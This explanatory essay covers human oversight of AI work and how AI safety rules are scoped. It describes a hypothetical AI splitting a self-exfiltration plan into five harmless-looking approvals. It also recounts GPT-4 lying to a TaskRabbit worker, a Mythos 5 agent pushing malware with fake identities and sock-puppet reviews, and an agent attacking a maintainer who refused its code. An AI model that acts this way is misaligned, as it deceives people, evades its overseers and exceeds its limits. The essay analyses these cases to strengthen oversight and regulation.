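In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 active for at least three months, average output rose to 2.09 times its level before the mandate, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. AI probably caused only part of this increase, because the main estimate of its effect, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is 1.46 times.

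The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
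| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not follow their AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. They do not show that reviewers still catch the same share of faulty changes, because the merge rate can stay the same while review gets much worse. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and reviewers reject 9 of those and nothing else. Then 91 changes merge, and one of them is faulty. If the number of faulty changes later rises to 20 and reviewers still reject only 9 of them, 91 changes still merge, but 11 of them are faulty.

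Reversals would reveal the difference only if somebody noticed the faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The measures would be even less likely to detect a fault that an agent had hidden on purpose, since nobody has a reason to reverse a change if its fault is well hidden. The study also does not show whether the AI reviewers were better or worse than the people they replaced.

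In one respect, people at this company seem to have taken more care with AI's work. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. Other research is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than people's, perhaps because agents often get simpler tasks. But those from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments.

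*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may have caused it. For contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent even in early 2024, before the study could detect any agents, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

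Researchers also disagree about how often open-source projects skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that those from people with little standing in a project got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. The second study calculated a rate for each project before combining the rates, so that very large projects could not dominate the result, which may explain some of the disagreement.

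Projects that skip review seem to do so selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that these projects merged 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. This is a sensible use of limited time if the unreviewed changes are as safe as they look.

The study also cautions that the number of comments and reviews may not reflect how closely anyone looked. Planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers found would be a more direct test.

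### Five harmless steps

Sorting work by apparent risk fails when each step of a dangerous plan looks safe. Suppose an AI system runs the office computers of a freight company, which intends to replace the system in spring. Because its objectives are faulty, the system tries to keep running elsewhere. Its plan has five steps, and a different employee has to approve each one.

| Step | Who approves it | The ordinary reason for it |
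|---|---|---|
| Rent space on an outside server | Purchasing clerk | Winter is the busy season |
| Copy the system's files to that server | Technician | Companies need backups |
| Set up an automatic monthly payment | Accountant | Late payments incur fees |
| Send security alerts to a new address | Security officer | The old mailbox is full |
| Leave a login open for the server | Network manager | Backups run at night |

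If each of the five employees has a 30 per cent chance of catching a bad step, independently of the others, the plan gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, which makes them quite a good defence. But each of these steps has an innocent explanation, and the employee who sees it knows nothing about the other four. If that lowers the chance of catching each step to 2 per cent, the plan gets past all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent.

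Doubling each of the five employees' chance of recognising the plan, from 2 per cent to 4, would only reduce the chance that it gets through from 90 per cent to 82. Adding a sixth employee who saw all five requests together, and recognised the plan half the time, would reduce it from 90 per cent to 45.

As with the bridge critics, the first figure depends on the employees making mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same misleading summary and always miss the plan together, it gets through 70 per cent of the time instead of 17.

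The GTG-1002 hackers divided their campaign in the same way to get Claude's help. In the freight company, people are in Claude's position.

### When an AI system needs somebody's help

A system can also look for people who will give it something it lacks. In 2023, testers examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The testers operated the site on the model's behalf. The model needed somebody to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker was free to refuse and suspicious enough to ask, but had no way to check the answer.

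A worker's refusal may not prevent anything if the system needs only one helper and can ask somebody else. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one person agrees after 20 independent requests is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In Drexler's bridge example, by contrast, one honest critic could expose the flaw.

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise with seven models, an AI agent needed a particular person's approval and did not get it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, was running the exercise. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

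Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces a summary of the most serious run from AISI's technical report. Mythos 5 found a real open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, and submitted a change containing malicious code. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented identities and left a fake message telling other AI agents that the change had been approved.

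Another user of the site warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and then thanked that account for its verification. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, identifies the user as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. Demir began to doubt himself when two accounts disagreed with him, but he tested the code and confirmed he was right. The maintainer refused the change.

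Human judgement succeeded here, and the people involved had most of what the water engineer needs. Anyone could read the code, the maintainer had authority to refuse it, and neither he nor Demir had an evident reason to want it approved. Demir could also settle the argument by running the code in an isolated environment, without deciding which account to believe. The test carried some risk because the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

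AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The warning also came from somebody who had no duty to look. AISI's staff had full authority to stop the agents but were not watching the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. They ended every run within an hour.

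Rejecting an AI agent's work can also be unpleasant. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program matplotlib, describes rejecting a code change from an AI agent early in 2026. Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. The agent responded by searching for personal information about him and publishing an article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. He did not know who owned the agent, so a person may have directed more of this than he could tell.

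Shambaugh could answer publicly and did not depend on the agent's owner for a living. An employee might find it much easier to approve a doubtful request than to explain a refusal to a manager who wants the work finished. If a system can make refusal worse for a reviewer than approval, it does not have to persuade the reviewer that its plan is good.

### Who takes the blame

Organisations sometimes keep a person in an automated process who has little control over it but can be blamed if it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation and its makers.

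The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, who investigators found had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but her job was to watch a machine that seldom needed help, which people do badly, and Uber's engineers had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking.

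Green argues that policies on human oversight have the same effect inside governments. Senior officials choose an algorithm and decide how their agency will use it, but when it harms somebody, the blame falls on front-line staff who had little power over either decision. The policies can also make harm more likely, because officials who believe a person will catch errors are more willing to adopt a faulty algorithm.

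Blame can also spread so widely that nobody takes any. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Each of the freight company's five employees could truthfully say that the step they approved was harmless by itself. The company might accept this and blame nobody, or it might blame the network manager because he signed last. Either way, it would probably overlook whoever divided the approvals among five people who never compared them, although that person was best placed to prevent the harm.

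Green would move responsibility to the people who design such arrangements. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. A company could require similar evidence from its own managers. The freight company's managers would then have to show that somebody could recognise a plan spread over five requests, which they could not do.

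### When people lower the risk

A person in the pipeline reduces the danger when the work cannot continue without their agreement and they can recognise a reason to refuse. A water engineer, for example, is a stronger check if a new dose needs her approval than if it takes effect unless she objects. Her refusal must also bind the whole system, so that the same request cannot go to a colleague on the next shift.

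Managers can measure whether reviewers recognise bad requests by planting some. Suppose the water company adds 50 dangerous doses to the engineer's queue over a year, with a safeguard that prevents them from taking effect. If she rejects 15, her catch rate is about 30 per cent. If she rejects only 5 of another 50 after her workload doubles, the company can tell that the extra work has weakened the check, even if no accident has happened. The planted requests have to resemble what a faulty system would propose, since a reviewer who spots absurd doses may still miss subtle ones.

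Automated sorting can give people more time for difficult cases. A reviewer with an hour for 60 requests has one minute for each. If software clears 50 routine requests, the reviewer has six minutes for each of the other 10. But the software would probably clear the freight company's five steps as routine. So somebody also needs to review requests that have already gone through, including those that different departments approved, to see what they make possible together.

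People will still miss things, so it matters how long a mistaken approval lasts. Suppose the freight company's outside login expires every week unless somebody renews it, and the person renewing it has a 20 per cent chance of asking what the login is for and discovering the plan. If each renewal gets a fresh look, the chance that the plan survives ten of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the same busy manager renews the login every Monday from a list he no longer reads, the repeated renewals add no protection.

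## Should safety limits apply to the model, the system or the company?

Suppose a paint manufacturer buys a planning model from one developer and a chemistry model from another, and its engineers write a scaffold that connects them. The planning model can do little chemistry, and the chemistry model can only answer questions. But once the engineers give the scaffold access to an account with a chemicals supplier, the system could work out how to make a poison and order the ingredients.

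Lawmakers can write safety rules for models, for systems or for companies, and any of these could miss the danger.

| Rules apply to | What testers or inspectors examine | How they could miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The planner and the chemistry model, separately, before release | Neither is dangerous alone, and nobody has written the scaffold yet |
| Systems | Both models with their scaffold, tools and permissions | The engineers add the supplier account after the test |
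| Companies | Each developer's models, security and working practices | Neither developer controls the other's model, and the paint manufacturer develops no models |

A rule has to specify who it covers and what they must do, and each part can be based on a different unit, whether the model, the system or the company. For example, a law might cover companies that train large models and require them to test whole systems. Many current rules mix units in this way.

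### The units in current rules

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account how many people use it and what tools it has. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

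The duties for a system depend mainly on its use. For instance, systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit count as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and it mentions automation bias as a danger overseers should know about. These duties do not apply yet. When they do, they probably won't cover the paint manufacturer's system, because designing paint is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

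The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets rules for models that also take systems into account. It calls for developers to test a model with the kinds of scaffolds and tools that attackers or customers would realistically use. It also lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk.

California's SB 53 covers companies based on the models they train. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that some duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and give California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from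 internal use of their models. The reporting duty matters for composite systems because agents can work together inside a company before it releases anything, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also allows for combinations. According to the National Law Review, a frontier model only has to "materially contribute" to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier model that plans an attack could therefore meet the definition even if another model supplies the chemistry. But if every model in the group took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the definition would not cover the group.

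New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also place their duties on large developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, counts three states with laws on developers' safety frameworks. These laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order seeks to override state rules on AI, according to the Hoover Institution. ARI also complains, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

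Each developer's own framework therefore largely determines what it tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests with the best available scaffolds, on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better scaffolds may appear later. The framework also covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if OpenAI uses them only internally, and major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model.

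Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions in force in 2025, instructed testers to consider the scaffolds and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could use. It also called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in these techniques had accumulated. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Similarly, under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, testers add scaffolds so that their results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model.

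All three companies therefore test more than the model by itself, but mostly to find out what one model can do with help. These tests would cover the paint manufacturer's system only if one developer thought to add the other's model.

### When a rule requires two capabilities together

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches a "High" level of hacking ability. OpenAI maintains that this requirement depends on a combination of capabilities and applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

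Safety experts disputed this reading in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with High hacking ability but without the extra safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Fortune adds that the models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked independently for days, which seems to meet the condition.

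The dispute shows why a rule about combined capabilities has to specify where they may come from. The framework describes long-range autonomy as an ability of the model. But a scaffold can keep a hacking model on task for days, and in July agents used notes that others had left. If autonomy counts only when the model has it on its own, a company could run a system with both capabilities and never reach the threshold. The rule could close this gap by counting what the model can do in the system the company runs, but the company would then have to reassess the model whenever it made a major change to that system.

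In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Those measures apply inside the company, whether or not it releases the model.

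### Why regulate models?

There are far fewer advanced models than systems built on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A regulator can find these firms and hold them to account. Testing a model before release also helps every customer who later builds on it, and usually only the developer can retrain a model that turns out to be deceptive. The paint manufacturer could test its own system but could not correct a hidden fault in the planner.

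Another advantage, according to Caputo (2025), is that regulators could track who was training advanced models and roughly predict how capable the next one would be. This was possible because developers for years improved models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, and which takes a great deal of computing power. Caputo sees increasing evidence that this period is ending, which would weaken rules based on pretraining.

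Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a bill vetoed by California's governor in 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to spending longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's limit but beat many larger models at programming and mathematics. They also ask why dozens of small models working in parallel should be less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train.

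It is also hard to agree on what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the practice problems it trains on. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so California's limit applies only if generating the practice problems counts as training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules, such as leaving out discarded branches of a training run, would let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

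Regulators could instead define the limit by dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under the law. A computing limit avoids this problem because it applies before anyone runs a test. It is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, as long as nobody assumes that models below the limit are safe.

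### Why regulate systems?

The supplier account lets the paint manufacturer's system act on advice by ordering ingredients. Removing that account is much cheaper than retraining either model. A test of the whole system can check such permissions and include the effect of scaffolds, which changed a model's score by tens of percentage points in some experiments.

But regulators could not inspect every system, because companies build them constantly and an engineer can change one in minutes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrate on models in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley. They reason that a system typically has a single large model at its centre anyway. That describes many products fairly well, but not the paint manufacturer's system, in which two models supply different parts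 of the dangerous capability.

Rules that depend on how people use AI can also be very broad. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the website's software helps decide who sees the advertisement.

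A narrower rule could focus on dangerous permissions. It might require a test before any AI system can order regulated chemicals, and another when someone changes the models it uses to do so. The paint manufacturer would have to test its system, but the firm with the vacancy would not. The rule would still depend on officials listing the right permissions in advance, and powerful general models keep creating uses that nobody has listed.

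Testing systems also comes too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its developer may be at risk before any customer has built a system with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that customers usually lack the means to detect a deceptive model.

### Why regulate companies?

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year, such as $1 billion, on developing general AI. The company's duties would then extend to everything relevant it does, including how it protects secret algorithms, vets its staff and uses its models internally.

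They compare this choice with the way American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators can approve each drug because it stays much the same once it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank rather than each of its products because those products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages them badly. Advanced AI seems more like banking in this respect, because a developer can add a tool or remove a safeguard after release.

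The proposal deals well with dangerous combinations inside one company. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, while one of its weaker models has some. Testing each model separately could miss what the agent might do with the weaker model's information. A regulator with authority over the whole company could ask how the developer keeps the two models apart.

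Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, developers and regulators have to decide whether a small change to a model or its scaffold requires a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found, and report sooner before a particularly risky decision. They leave open how strict the other duties should be, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face.

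One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators in other industries already treat firms under common control as one. SB 53 takes a similar precaution by defining an affiliate as a person or firm that directly or indirectly controls another, is controlled by it, or shares its controller (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

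A more serious problem is that spending may not match danger. A developer that found a cheaper way to train models could reach the frontier while spending less than $1 billion. Dangerous abilities could also spread to older models that many people can run. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to that, although they think society would still need special rules for the leading companies. Their law would also not cover the paint manufacturer, since the company only connects models that others developed.

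They accept that a law could use a model to decide which companies it covers and then impose duties on the whole company, much as SB 53 does. Adding system tests to those duties would work better than applying every rule to models, systems or companies alone, because the law would apply to a few accountable companies, the tests would include tools and permissions, and a developer could still retrain or withdraw a single faulty model.

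This leaves systems that combine models from different companies. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics of the proposal fear that the industry would control the body or that the rules would stifle the industry. The body could at least arrange joint tests, which no developer can demand of a competitor. It would need help from the people who build systems out of these models, because they choose which models are used together in practice.

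### How many tests would that take?

Suppose a testing institute has 20 models and wants to try them in 10 scaffolds.

| Models working together | Combinations of models | Tests with 10 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 200 |
| Two | 190 | 1,900 |
| Three | 1,140 | 11,400 |

Twenty models can form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6). If each combination needed ten tests and each test took a day, testing the pairs one after another would take more than five years. Adding a twenty-first model would create 20 more pairs and 190 more groups of three, which would need another 2,100 tests.

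Even these figures are too low. If one model plans and the other acts, the two can swap roles, so testing every pair would take 3,800 tests. The table also leaves out differences in tools and permissions, and teams made up of copies of one model. Nearly all the agents in the July incident ran on the same model, so a programme that tested only different models together would have missed most of what that group could do.

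Testers could save time by using one strong scaffold instead of ten, which would reduce the number of tests of pairs from 1,900 to 190. But a scaffold that works well with one model may work badly with another, so using two or three would be safer.

Testers could also choose combinations by what each model contributes. Three capable planners and three other models with dangerous specialist knowledge form only nine planner-and-specialist pairs. Testers would have to choose the specialists for their knowledge, because a list of the strongest models overall could leave out the weaker model with secret biological data in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

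Testing arrangements at random works badly when dangerous ones are rare. If 19 of the 1,900 arrangements are dangerous and testers try 100 at random, they have about a 36 per cent chance of missing all 19.

Raman and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate how models interact, because tests of individual models may greatly understate the risk. They also recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. Suppose a score of 80 on a test means a system is dangerous, and adding a second model has never raised a score by more than 15 points. A developer could then require safeguards for any single model that scores 65 or more. For models that anyone can download, Raman and colleagues suggest a wide margin, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

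Margins can restrict models unnecessarily, since some that score 65 will never become dangerous in any combination. They can also be too small, because the next gain may exceed the largest so far. A better method of dividing work might add 30 points.

Some dangerous combinations will get past the tests, and people will have to find them after release. SB 53 requires the state to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and it generally gives developers 15 days to report one. If several developers report similar incidents, officials may notice a combination that no single developer could see.

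Developers can also monitor the models they run. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. A person or program could have monitored what the agents did even if nobody had predicted that they would build a message board.

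### Looking for abilities that only a group has

Monitoring for harmful actions may not reveal that a group of agents has become much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for tasks that a group routinely solves but none of its members can solve alone. If these tasks covered a wide enough range of mental abilities, the group would count as a patchwork AGI.

A tester could check for such an ability by running a task with the whole group and then with each member separately. Suppose four agents together find a flaw in a bank's software, and each then fails alone. For a fair comparison, each agent would need as much computing as the whole group, as in the experiments with equal budgets. It would also be worth giving one agent every member's permissions and repeating the test. If that agent succeeded, the group's advantage would come from combining its members' separate access,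 and the bank could remove that advantage by closing an account.

Nobody could run such comparisons for every task, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest other warning signs. Investigators could map which agents exchange information and look for a small group that keeps working closely together. They could also look for sudden improvements in what groups can solve, especially if the same agents are acquiring more computing power. Gradual improvement might never trigger a clear alarm, so investigators would have to track trends as well as thresholds.

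Agents can copy themselves, disappear and return under new names, so a map of their contacts is hard to keep accurate. Capable agents might also learn to stay just below a known limit. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some limits secret, much as financial auditors do not announce everything they will check.

The map would also have to show actual messages, not just the connections a company meant to allow. In July, OpenAI thought its agents were isolated, so a diagram of its intended design would not have shown them as a group. If agents from ten companies work together, each company may see only its own part. Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents trading in a controlled market that keeps permanent records, but anyone who controlled those records would gain considerable power. Companies would also be reluctant to share messages that contain customers' data or business plans.

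### Who is responsible when the parts come from different firms?

Suppose a dishonest employee uses the paint manufacturer's system to make a poison and injures several people. The employee is guilty of a crime, but the victims may also want compensation from the firms that made the crime possible. The two developers can show that their models passed every test. The supplier filled an order that looked ordinary. The manufacturer can say that it bought both models from developers who had called them safe.

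The manufacturer has the weakest excuse, because it chose the combination and was the only firm that knew about all the parts. It could have tested the whole system or required a person to approve each order. But it may have had no staff who understood the danger, and it could not see how either developer had trained its model.

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to companies that build systems with them. The firm that puts a high-risk system on the market is responsible for that system, and its suppliers must agree in writing to give the firm the information and technical access it needs. If another firm substantially modifies the system, that firm takes over the responsibility.

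The rules help less when a firm builds something dangerous that is not on the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute, so the paint manufacturer would not take on a developer's duties for either model, even though its scaffold created the danger. SB 53 would not cover the company either, because it has not trained a frontier model.

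When employees jointly cause harm, a court can often hold their company liable without working out each person's share. Tomašev and colleagues suggest creating something similar for groups of AI agents. But a group of agents that forms for an afternoon may have no registered name, money or directors, as a company does.

They would therefore require each agent, and any agent it creates, to have an identity that is hard to forge and can be traced to a legally responsible owner. Agents might also have to deposit money before taking on dangerous work, and their owners might need insurance. Insurers would have reason to ask which other agents a client's agent deals with, and to charge more for risky combinations.

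Even if every owner were identified, a court would have to divide the cost among them. Suppose the poisoning causes £10 million in losses, and the court holds the manufacturer 60 per cent responsible and each of the two developers 20 per cent. The manufacturer owes £6 million but has only £2 million. If each firm pays only its own share, the victims receive £6 million, £2 million from each firm. If the law lets the victims claim the full amount from any of the firms, they can recover all £10 million, and the developers have to make up the missing £4 million.

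The second arrangement gives developers a reason to find out what their customers are connecting. It also holds them responsible for decisions they did not make, so they might refuse to sell to small firms or demand to inspect their customers' systems. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot make these checks, and it cannot recall the model after the first poisoning.
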